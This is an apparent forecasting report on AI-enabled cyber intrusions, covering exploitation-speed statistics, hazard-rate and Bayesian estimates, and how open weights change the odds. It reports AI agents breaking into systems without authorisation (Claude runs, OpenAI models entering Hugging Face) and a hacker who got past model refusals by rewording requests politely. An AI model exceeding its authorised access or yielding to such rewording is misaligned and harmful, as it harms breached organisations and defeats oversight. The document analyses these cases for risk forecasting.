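The best-known version of this claim comes from Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the company's annual report on data breaches. It says attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. It also reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, and that more breaches began this way than with stolen passwords or other credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

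These figures predate Mythos Preview. CPO Magazine says they cover November 2024 to October 2025, and Verizon notes that the data predate the latest models. They therefore can't show how those models affected attacks.

The announcement doesn't measure how quickly flaws are exploited with and without AI. Some of the report's evidence on AI comes from Anthropic's study of banned accounts, which doesn't show how soon after a flaw was disclosed the account holders attacked anyone.

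Some attacks do begin within hours. In November 2026, researchers published more than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing patients' medical records. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers were exploiting five of them on VulnCheck's decoy servers within 24 hours. But some attacks were this fast long before language models could write exploits. In 2015, attacks using Hacking Team's leaked Flash exploit rose within a day.

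In VulnCheck's catalog, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This is a substantial drop, but the median would be much lower if attackers could exploit most flaws within hours. The catalog also adds many old flaws, which keep the median high.

Several other causes could produce the same trend:

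- **More disclosures.** If attackers exploit a constant share of new flaws within a month, more disclosures will mean more fast attacks. Disclosures in the first half of 2026 were about 46% above the average half-year of 2025. That alone would raise VulnCheck's 40 fast n-days to about 58, roughly half of the increase to 75. AI would still be an indirect cause if it found the extra flaws, but it wouldn't have made attackers faster.
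- **Better reporting.** Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies that protect WordPress websites and began assigning many more CVE numbers. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 new entries. When such a company both publishes flaws and watches for attacks, it may record exploitation sooner.
- **A trend that began earlier.** Mandiant's average time to exploit had completed most of its fall by 2024, when AI agents were still weak.
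- **Public exploit code.** Attackers can copy code that researchers publish, including code that researchers wrote with AI. Exploitation would then speed up even if the attackers used no AI themselves.

Slow patching can help explain why more breaches start with a flaw, though it doesn't make the first attack come sooner. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog, down from 38% a year earlier according to CyberScoop, while the number they had to fix rose by nearly 50%. When a flaw stays open 11 days longer, attackers have more time to use it even if they work no faster. The 31% share could also have risen partly because other ways of breaking in became less common.

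Software makers do not seem to have become slower at fixing flaws. Mosk tracked flaws that one outside programme reported to vendors and found no slowdown at Glasswing firms. The results make an increase of more than about 13% in repair time unlikely. The delay that Verizon measured comes later, when customers install the patches.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) makes the strongest case that AI is already involved, saying that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Greig quotes a more tentative explanation, that attackers may "possibly" find it easier to have AI compare old and patched versions of a program than to search for new zero-days. This explanation is plausible, since Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into working exploits, but it doesn't show how many attackers used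 a model this way.

A better test would compare similar flaws that differ in how easily AI can exploit them. If AI is speeding up attacks, the delay between disclosure and exploitation should shrink most for the flaws AI can exploit easily, and it should start shrinking when attackers get capable models. Mosk's data include too few cases so far for this test. Of the Glasswing flaws published since the launch, attackers first exploited only five in the 90 days after disclosure.

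### Limited capacity or a delay?

Attacks did not double when disclosures did, Mosk suggests, because attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the highest return. If criminals have time to exploit ten new flaws a month and monthly disclosures rise from 500 to 1,000, they can choose from a longer list, but they still exploit ten. The share exploited falls from 2% to 1%, and the ten they choose may be more damaging than before.

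Attackers also may not need more flaws, because once they can take over a server with one, having others adds little. In the OpenEMR case, VulnCheck's decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days, but these came from 12 internet addresses and used only eight flaws, two of which dated from earlier in the year. Old flaws also remain useful. Halfway through 2026, 46% of the exploited flaws that Cisco Talos (2026) was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier.

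Alternatively, attackers may not yet have had good enough models. They had no authorised access to Mythos Preview, and the first open-weight model to complete the same simulated network attack came out in July. Most of the evidence above ends too early to show that model's effects. Mosk's count covers exploited flaws published up to May, and VulnCheck's report ends in June.

Epoch AI mentions, as an argument against this explanation, that the release of GPT-5.5 did not cause a catastrophe even though the model rivals Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so its release is a poor guide to what attackers would do with an equally capable open-weight model.

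Attackers' limited capacity or need seems the better explanation for the first half of 2026. Public exploit code grew about as fast as disclosures at the Glasswing firms, but exploitation did not. If writing exploits had been the main obstacle, more of that code should have led to attacks. However, the rise in fast n-day exploitation suggests that attackers' capacity may already have begun to grow. A delay before they adopt better models could also matter much more in 2027.

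The two explanations make partly different predictions for that year:

- **If attackers are short of time for the rest of the attack**, such as choosing victims, moving through their networks and collecting money, then better exploit-writing models will change little. VulnCheck's count of fast n-days should stay near 75 per half-year, or grow slowly, and the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit should keep falling if disclosures keep rising.
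- **If attackers have been waiting for better models**, fast n-day exploitation should rise sharply after those models spread, even if disclosures level off, as Talos expects. Attackers should also begin exploiting flaws in less popular products that were not previously worth the work.

A sharp rise in the count would not completely settle the question. If the limit is a shortage of people skilled at writing exploits, a capable open-weight model would remove it and produce the same rise as the end of a delay. AI agents could also take over the later steps. A flat count at the end of 2027, after more than a year of access to such models, would be more informative because it would suggest that the main limit is something else.

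The number of zero-days in Glasswing products could rise or fall. At the launch, more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unpatched. If vendors patch most of them before attackers have comparable models, the number should fall below about four a month during 2027. If patching takes too long, attackers could use their own models to find some of the same flaws first, and the number would rise.

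## Can past exploitation rates anchor a forecast of AI-led intrusions?

Past exploitation rates are a reasonable guide to how quickly criminals pick up a finished tool and how long the public takes to learn of an attack, but a poor guide to when attackers will first misuse a new AI ability. Known cases involving AI agents are better evidence for that, though there are so few that they are consistent with a wide range of rates.

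Experienced forecasters usually start from past rates. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, one forecaster describes starting with a historical base rate on any topic and then adjusting it for the current context. Another sets a baseline from whatever data exist and then asks why it might be wrong. A baseline drawn from past exploitation rates might be wrong for AI-led intrusions for several reasons.

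### How well the old cases fit

A software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch. In Mosk's data, the monthly chance that attackers would begin exploiting a flaw fell to about a quarter of its early level after three months. A forecast that assumed the same decline for AI would probably be wrong, because no patch removes a model's general ability to hack. The risk is more likely to grow, even after three months without misuse, as models get cheaper and more attackers learn to use them. A closed model is a partial exception, since its developer can ban accounts and strengthen safeguards.

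Time-to-exploit figures also leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. The delays for AI likewise cover only abilities that attackers went on to misuse, and nobody keeps a list of the demonstrated abilities that attackers ignored. The exploitation rate in Mosk's data, 16 in 1,000, would not be a good estimate of the share of AI abilities that get misused. Attackers can ignore most flaws because a few are enough to get in, whereas a model that can hack is useful against many targets.

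Reports of intrusions lag behind the intrusions themselves, sometimes because nobody has looked for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins by Claude when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face breach became public. A count made before that review would have missed all three, although the evidence was already in Anthropic's records.

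Exploitation rates are changing. VulnCheck's catalog shows a recent rise in fast n-day exploitation. A ten-year average would mostly describe attackers who had no AI agents, but a one-year average would use much less data.

These problems affect some parts of a forecast more than others, so it makes sense to choose a reference class for each part separately:

| Part of the forecast | Most suitable past cases | Main weakness |
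|---|---|---|
| First demonstration to first hostile use | Earlier AI abilities that attackers later misused | Only two cases, with uncertain dates |
| First hostile use to repeated use | Known AI-agent attackers, then leaked tools | Most of the agent cases come from one company |
| Repeated use to widespread use | Leaked tools and exploit kits | The data are old and rarely count attackers |
| Attack to public report | Published investigations of agent attacks | Attacks that nobody noticed are missing |
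| Which flaws agents will exploit | Recently exploited software flaws | Attackers chose them when the work cost more |

### The chance of a first misuse

OpenAI's best models have broken into Zero Energy, the well-secured practice network, without human help. A forecaster might want to know how soon an attacker will misuse a closed model to do the same to a real organisation.

Earlier AI abilities give a rough starting rate. One took 8 to 21 months to go from demonstration to first known hostile use, and another took at most 10. A third, which Mythos Preview demonstrated in April 2026, went at least four months without known misuse of that class of model. To estimate the monthly hazard rate, the forecaster divides the two first uses by the total months of waiting for all three abilities, because leaving out the third would overstate how fast attackers were. This gives 2 ÷ (21 + 10 + 4), or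 0.06 a month, if the first delay was 21 months, and 2 ÷ (8 + 10 + 4), or 0.09, if it was 8.

The true rate is probably lower, because demonstrated abilities that attackers never took up are missing from the calculation. A closed model's safeguards should also slow misuse. The forecaster might therefore choose 0.05 a month, which is a judgement and not a measurement. If the hazard rate H stays constant, the chance that the event happens within t months is:

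> Chance within t months = 1 − e^(−Ht)

At a constant rate of 5% a month, the chance of at least one misuse within 12 months is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 12), or 45%. It is 26% for six months and 70% for two years. Multiplying 5% by 12 would give 60%, which is too high because it counts later misuses as well as the first. Over two years, the same shortcut would give an impossible 120%.

If the hazard rate changes, the forecaster adds up the monthly rates and uses the total in place of Ht. The table shows how much this matters, even though the rate starts at 0.05 in every row:

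| Change in the monthly hazard rate | Total over 12 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter after three months, as for software flaws | 0.26 | 23% |
| Stays the same | 0.60 | 45% |
| Doubles after six months | 0.90 | 59% |

A forecaster who borrowed only the starting rate from another field might be roughly right, but also assuming that the hazard falls over time, as it does for software flaws, would halve the forecast for no good reason. The 45% covers only closed models, and including open-weight models would raise it.

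Most forecasting questions depend on whether somebody reports an event by a deadline, so an attack reported later doesn't count. The chance of an attack within the year is 45%. If the report takes two months, as it did for GTG-1002, the attack has to happen in the first ten months, and the chance of that is 39%. With a nine-month delay, it is 14%. If investigators also miss half of all such attacks, they eventually discover an average of 0.025 a month. With the two-month delay, the chance of a report within the year is then 22%.

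### From first misuse to widespread use

A forecast of widespread use also has to include the time that other attackers take to follow the first. Ten months is a plausible guess for the average, since agent-led intrusion went from first to repeated use in at most 11 months, and leaked tools took between eight days and 21 months to reach wider use.

Adding the medians of the two stages can understate the median time for both together. With a constant hazard rate of 0.05 per month, the median wait for the first misuse is 13.9 months. If the second stage has a constant rate of 0.1 per month, its median is 6.9 months. The two medians add up to 20.8 months, but the median time for both stages together is 24.6 months.

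Adding the median lengths of two stages can underestimate the median total. Suppose each stage independently takes 1, 2 or 30 months, with equal chances. Each stage has a median of two months, so the medians add up to four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 31, 31, 32, 32 and 60 months, and their median is 31. Although each stage is more likely to be fast than slow, there is a five-in-nine chance that at least one will take 30 months.

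Each of the two stages in this example takes 11 months on average, so together they average 22 months. But an average alone doesn't give the chance of meeting a deadline, and none of the possible totals here is close to 22 months.

The median total also depends on whether the stages tend to be slow together. Suppose strong safeguards delayed both the first misuse and the imitators, so that both stages were always fast, middling or slow at the same time. The only possible totals would then be 2, 4 and 60 months, and the median would be four, which equals the sum of the two stages' medians. Real stages are probably only partly linked, because good safeguards would slow both but unrelated causes would also slow each one separately.

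Forecasters usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random delay for each stage, adds the delays, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the total falls within the deadline. For the two stages above, with rates of 0.05 and 0.1 and independent delays, the chance of widespread use within 24 months is 49%. A forecaster who added the medians instead would have thought widespread use by then was clearly more likely than not.

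### Estimating a rate from three cases

Once an ability is in use, a forecaster can estimate how often new attackers adopt it. In the 12 months after GTG-1002's campaign in mid-September 2025, Anthropic identified three more attackers who carried out agent-led intrusions with a closed model: the French-speaking activist, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the criminal who attacked AI companies. This count excludes JadePuffer because its model is unknown.

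Three cases in 12 months is 0.25 a month, but three cases could easily come from a much higher or lower underlying rate. Bayesian statistics deals with this by combining the data with a prior, which is a starting assumption about how plausible each possible rate is. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when there is little other information. For counts like these, it has the same effect on the average estimate as adding half a case:

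> Average estimate = (3 + 0.5) ÷ 12 = 0.29 new attackers a month

The possible rates around this average follow a gamma distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. Ninety percent of the distribution lies between about 0.09 and 0.59 a month, or between one new attacker every 11 months and one every seven weeks. The extra half-case that the Jeffreys prior adds matters most when no cases have occurred yet. After 12 months without a case, the simple calculation gives a rate of zero, as if the event were impossible, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.04 a month.

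The earlier hazard rate of 0.05 is for the first misuse of a new and harder ability, while this 0.29 is for each additional attacker who adopts a method that already works, so the two do not conflict.

Uncertainty about the rate greatly affects the estimated chance of many new attackers. If the rate were exactly 0.29 a month, the chance of at least ten new attackers in the next 12 months would be only 0.3%. Allowing for the whole range of possible rates raises it to 3%, because the rate might be much higher. If every possible rate also doubles, for instance because agents improve, the chance is 25%. Whether adoption is speeding up therefore matters more than the exact rate in the past year, and three cases are far too few to show a trend.

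The 90% interval also accounts only for the small number of cases, not for undetected attackers or slow publication. If investigators have not yet published anything about the last three months, the three cases came from nine months of observation, and the average estimate rises to 3.5 ÷ 9, or 0.39. All three cases appeared in a single Anthropic report. If the company had not published it, the count would have been zero and the estimate 0.04, well outside the interval.

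### What EPSS can predict

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is probably the best-known use of past exploitation to predict future attacks. The original version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019), estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a flaw within 12 months of its publication. Current scores cover the next 30 days.

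Jacobs and colleagues studied 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within a year of publication. Every flaw had been public for the full 12 months, so censoring did not distort the rate. It is more than twice the rate in Mosk's data, probably because Jacobs and colleagues used data from companies that detect attack attempts on networks, while Mosk relied on catalogs.

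The system adds up points for 16 features of a flaw, including the vendor, what the flaw lets an attacker do and whether exploit code exists. It then converts the total into a probability:

> Chance of exploitation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Every flaw starts with a score of −6.18. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker run code (0.57 points) from another computer (0.23), and its public record links to three web pages (1.40). Its total of −3.98 gives a 1.8% chance of exploitation within a year. If the flaw were in a Microsoft product, it would get another 2.44 points, raising the chance to 18%. If somebody then published exploit code, another 1.50 points would raise the chance to 49%.

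None of the 16 features in EPSS describes the attackers. Their number, skills and costs affect the points only through what attackers did in 2016–2019, so EPSS cannot predict the arrival of a new kind of attacker. Suppose AI agents make it worthwhile to attack obscure products, and the true chance that the first version of this flaw is exploited rises from 1.8% to 6%. Its score will stay at 1.8% until someone recalculates the points from newer attacks. Adding "AI agents exist" as a feature in advance would not help, because the old data contain no agent attacks from which to calculate its points.

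A newer version of EPSS would learn from recent attacks, but it still would not forecast the number of attackers, because a flaw counts as exploited whether one group or fifty use it. It is more useful for guessing which flaws agents will exploit. JadePuffer's agent, for example, got in through a flaw that was already public.

The scores can also help detect a change after it begins. If 1,000 flaws each have a 1.8% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about 18. If they exploit 60, something has changed, although the scores can't show whether AI is the reason.

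### Published risk models

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at SaferAI have tried to estimate how much harm AI adds to existing cybercrime. They first estimate the harm from a type of attack without AI, then ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular test tasks. They combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

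Estimated annual harm is the number of attackers multiplied by the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack. If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 in damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the harm rises to about $51 million, roughly five times as much, because the increases multiply (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

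*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. With the best models of 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine, most of all for amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios.

The numbers are less reliable than the method. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the role of five different experts, gave the estimates for the other eight. It also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected a much larger increase in harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

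AI seemed to reduce harm in two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI. This removed some of the rare, very high values and lowered the average, which probably explains part of the apparent benefit. Murray and colleagues describe the results as illustrative and warn against reading them as a forecast.

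The researchers acknowledge that the method is also hard to use for a new kind of attacker. Their example is amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If no amateurs do this today, the starting number is zero, and any multiple of it is also zero. The forecaster needs an absolute rate instead, such as the 0.05 a month used above. The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities.

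*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's risk becomes unacceptable. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, such as a model's ability, the number of attackers and the strength of defences. Each link specifies how one variable changes the probabilities of another, so new evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the rest.

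A network with two variables shows how this works. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that at least ten criminal groups already use AI agents. If they do, there is a 60% chance that a security company will report a new case in the next three months. If they don't, the chance is 10%. When a report appears, the forecaster's estimate rises from 30% to (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 72%. If three months pass without one, it falls to 16%. The absence of a report is weak evidence, however, if investigators often miss attacks.

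Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks partly because they can combine test results, attack reports and expert opinion when data are scarce. They consider Monte Carlo simulations more dependent on historical data. The two methods can be used together, as in the SaferAI models, which run Monte Carlo simulations on a Bayesian network, with experts supplying the missing numbers. Neither method makes up for the lack of data on AI-enabled attacks. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats they sell protection against, and that the network's structure needs continual revision, as do its numbers.

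One suggested test is whether a network given only earlier data would have predicted GTG-1002's campaign. This is a sensible check, but it would be more convincing with attacks that happen after the network is finished. Anyone building a network now already knows about GTG-1002 and could adjust the numbers, even unintentionally, until the prediction fits.

In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) forecasts developments from 2026 to 2028 but gives no probabilities. Koch expects faster phishing and quicker exploitation of published flaws within six months of May 2026, partly autonomous reconnaissance after 6 to 18 months, and criminal services that sell ready-made agent workflows after 18 to 36 months. Koch also expects many petty criminals to rent tools that do some of the hacking for them, but doesn't expect all of them to become advanced hackers.

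This forecast is difficult to score. GTG-1002's agents had already done mostly autonomous reconnaissance in September 2025, so Koch presumably means it will become common, but does not specify how common. Someone who expects five such attackers in 2027 and someone who expects 5,000 could both agree with the forecast.

Dean (2025) assumed in *Security Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, that Chinese developers would still be about six months behind American ones in 2026. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, lagged by four to seven months, which is consistent with Dean's assumption. But AISI compared released models on hacking tests, while Dean was describing the overall lead of the companies' best internal systems.

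### How earlier probability forecasts turned out

Four forecasts with probabilities have resolved. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked in December 2024 about the last three weeks of that year. dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely* (2023) asked about a disaster attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The third is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a disruptive attack by a state. The fourth, from a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium in 2025.

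The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an AI system breaking into another computer by itself before 2025 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
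| AI-enabled state attack disrupting critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026 | 4% | No | 0.0016 |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating reaching medium by the end of 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The three excellent scores show little about forecasting skill, because forecasts that give low probabilities to rare events usually score well. If the forecasts of 5%, 1% and 4% were right and the events were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them happened. If the true probabilities were three times as high, that chance would still be about 73%.

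The forecasters did worse at predicting technical progress. The survey's median forecast for the best score on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, was 62% by the end of 2025. The score rose from 35% to 82%, a gain of 47 points instead of the expected 27. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. The forecasters generally expected rapid AI progress, and half thought AI would surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

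In mid-2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated* (2025) was July 2028, with a 25% chance of the event happening before 30 January 2027. By November 2025, the median had moved to 20 November 2028. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) reports that the attacker stole data and carried out other unauthorised activity over several days.

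If that breach meets the question's criteria, it came six months before the date by which forecasters had given such an event a 25% chance of happening, and more than two years before the later median. Together with the Cybench result, this suggests that forecasters have expected new hacking abilities to arrive later than they do. The breach alone does not prove that the forecast was bad, since events with less than a 25% chance happen fairly often.

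Some forecasts can't be scored from the question alone. A Metaculus forecast from only three people gave a 19% chance of a large-scale attack in 2025 with generative AI as an important cause. Its score is a poor 0.66 if GTG-1002's campaign counts as large-scale, and a good 0.04 if no attack that year does.

Newer forecasts cover longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and experienced forecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031. Cyberattacks were among the causes respondents mentioned most often, but these figures cover every cause, including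 errors in critical infrastructure and military systems.

The same experts forecast the cybercrime losses that people would report to the FBI, depending on how fast AI improves:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These forecasts look low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. If losses kept growing at 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, more than the median forecast for rapid progress. But experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in the rapid case.

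The experts may have reasoned that such fast growth could not last. Even if their forecasts are right, we will learn little from them about agent-led intrusions, because many of the experts expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages, to be a main cause of the losses. An agent that broke into a company to steal its secrets might add nothing to the total.

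## How should open weights and wider access to models change the forecast?

A capable open-weight model should raise a forecast of AI-led intrusions, because attackers can use it even if the developer of a closed model would refuse, monitor or ban them. The size of the increase depends mainly on when the weights are released and how quickly attackers start using them.

### Four routes to the same ability

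The earlier estimate of 45% was the chance that somebody would misuse a closed model within 12 months to break into a well-secured organisation, as OpenAI's models broke into Zero Energy. An attacker could also download an open-weight model of the same ability or steal a closed model's weights, and a state could build its own model. These routes compete, in the sense that whichever succeeds first ends the wait. If they are independent, their hazard rates add:

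> Chance within t months = 1 − e^(−(H₁t₁ + H₂t₂ + …))

Each H is the monthly hazard rate for one route, and the t beside it is the number of months that route is open before the deadline.

Suppose the closed-model rate stays at 0.05 a month and open weights add 0.20 a month from the day they arrive. If they arrive after ten months, the total over the year is 0.05 × 12 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.0, and the chance of an attack rises from 45% to 63%. If they arrive after five months, the total is 2.0 and the chance is 86%. Nobody has measured either rate. They are illustrations, and other choices give quite different answers:

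| Monthly rate added by open weights | Weights arrive after 10 months | Weights arrive after 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.20 | 63% | 86% |
| 0.40 | 75% | 97% |

Five months may be the more realistic delay. If the forecast starts in early December 2026, that delay would end in early May 2027. GPT-6 Astra, one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, was out by 23 October 2026, when Moonshot compared its new model with it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a date between late February and late May 2027. Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, gives late April or May.

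A ten-month lag is possible, since solving Zero Energy was a large jump even for OpenAI. A forecaster who thought five and ten months equally likely would average 86% and 63% to get about 75%.

Adding the rates assumes that the attackers who use open weights are all new, but some would otherwise have misused a closed model. If everyone who would have misused a closed model switched to open weights as soon as they came out, the closed-model rate would drop to zero from then on, and the 86% would fall to 81%. The overlap makes little difference as long as the open-weight rate is much higher than the closed-model rate.

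The forecast should change much less if the question requires a public report. The earlier example assumed that reports take two months and that investigators miss half of all closed-model attacks, which gave a 22% chance of a report within the year. With open weights, no provider monitors how the model is used, so suppose investigators identify only a quarter of the attacks. If the weights arrive after five months, the chance of an attack is 86%, but the chance of a report is 39%. If they arrive after ten months, the chance of a report stays at 22%, because nobody would have time to report an open-weight attack before the deadline.

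Theft is the hardest route to estimate. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) notes that closed models "can be breached" but does not estimate how often. A rate of 0.01 a month for theft followed by an attack would raise the original forecast from 45% to 51%. A thief would have good reason to keep quiet, as the espionage group Buckeye presumably did with its variants of the NSA's tools. If the thief published the weights instead, attackers would have an open-weight model with almost no lag.

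A state with its own model doesn't have to wait for someone else to release one. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggested that states with enough computing power could train systems to find flaws on demand in a particular target's software. It also estimated that Chinese developers could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month, and the model matched the later Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the estimate was about right for that kind of test.

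States may already have begun using autonomous hacking systems. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used them against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Investigators would need to identify the model such a group was running to tell which route it took. A state's own model matters more for first hostile use than for widespread use, because spies seldom have a reason to share their tools.

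### Which parts of an attack get easier

The clearest change is that anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can use it without the developer keeping logs. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from using closed models because such logs could later expose their methods and targets.

But monitoring has not always hindered attackers much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions and claimed to have permission, and the agent did much of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got around the objection by wording the request more politely. Investigators found the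 hacker's full name and LinkedIn profile because the hacker had edited a CV on a hacked server used to launch the attacks.

Open weights of the same ability would have given attackers like this one little extra help. They would help more where closed models have stronger safeguards, as the newest ones may. The earlier rate of new attackers also depends heavily on how single cases are classified. If these attacks count as agent-led, there were four closed-model cases in 12 months instead of three, and the average estimate rises from 0.29 to 0.38 new attackers a month.

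No developer can recall open weights, but the police can shut down criminal services that rent out access to them. Judging by Uren's examples of past disruptions, that would help for a few months. The police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024, and it was back by October. SystemBC, another criminal service, returned within three months, and the DanaBot malware returned within six. Even if every open-weight attacker depended on such services, losing them for three months would lower the 86% forecast only to 75%.

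Hardware is a more serious obstacle, at least at first. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Nathan Lambert guesses that a model of that size would need about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $10,000 a day. Saxe says GLM-5.2 runs on eight of the newer H200s. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary computer too.

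But attackers can share chips. If 200 criminals shared Lambert's $10,000-a-day system, each would pay $50 a day. Saxe expects a black market in access to privately hosted models, like the existing ones in malware and stolen passwords. Legitimate companies also host open-weight models cheaply, although they can log what users do. The need for hardware is therefore more likely to delay criminals by weeks or months than to keep them out.

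Even with open weights and an agent that can search for vulnerable systems, criminals still have to decide which victims are worth attacking, find buyers for stolen data and launder ransoms. The leaked tools suggest that these remaining steps strongly affect how fast a capability spreads. Criminals were quickest to reuse tools when they already had victims and paying customers, as with Hacking Team's Flash exploit. Babuk's code, which supplied only the last stage of an attack, took the longest to be reused, probably seven months.

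An open-weight agent automates much more of an attack than Babuk's code did, but it is harder to set up than Mirai. An established ransomware group could probably use one within weeks, since it already knows how to collect money. A newcomer might need many months. The illustrative rate of 0.20 means an average wait of five months, a little less than Babuk's seven. The other three leaks would justify a much higher rate, but they are famous because attackers used them quickly.

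Some releases may attract few users. CAISI found that a month after release, Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. A few attackers can still use a model that is rarely downloaded, but widespread use probably depends more on popularity, because popular models get more free tools and instructions.

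### Does restricting access help?

AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models, much like Toner's "adaptation buffer". The argument is strong for organisations that can act quickly, because a lag of four to seven months is about three to five times the 43-day median time to patch that Verizon reports.

This argument is weaker for factories and utilities. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations in which only 15% patched their industrial control systems at least once a month. Organisations in most sectors patched quarterly or less often, so the lag would allow one or two rounds of patches at best. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, which earlier access to a model wouldn't completely solve.

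Restricted early access, as in Project Glasswing, is meant to make the preparation time more useful. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* compares it to telling a vendor about a flaw before telling the public. The company, which releases open-weight models itself, proposes widening access in stages, first to selected defenders, then to the public with monitoring, and finally by releasing the weights if the evidence supports it.

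Which defenders get access then matters a great deal. IAPS found no sign that Glasswing included major makers of industrial control systems, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, although unpaid volunteers maintain much of the software that others rely on.

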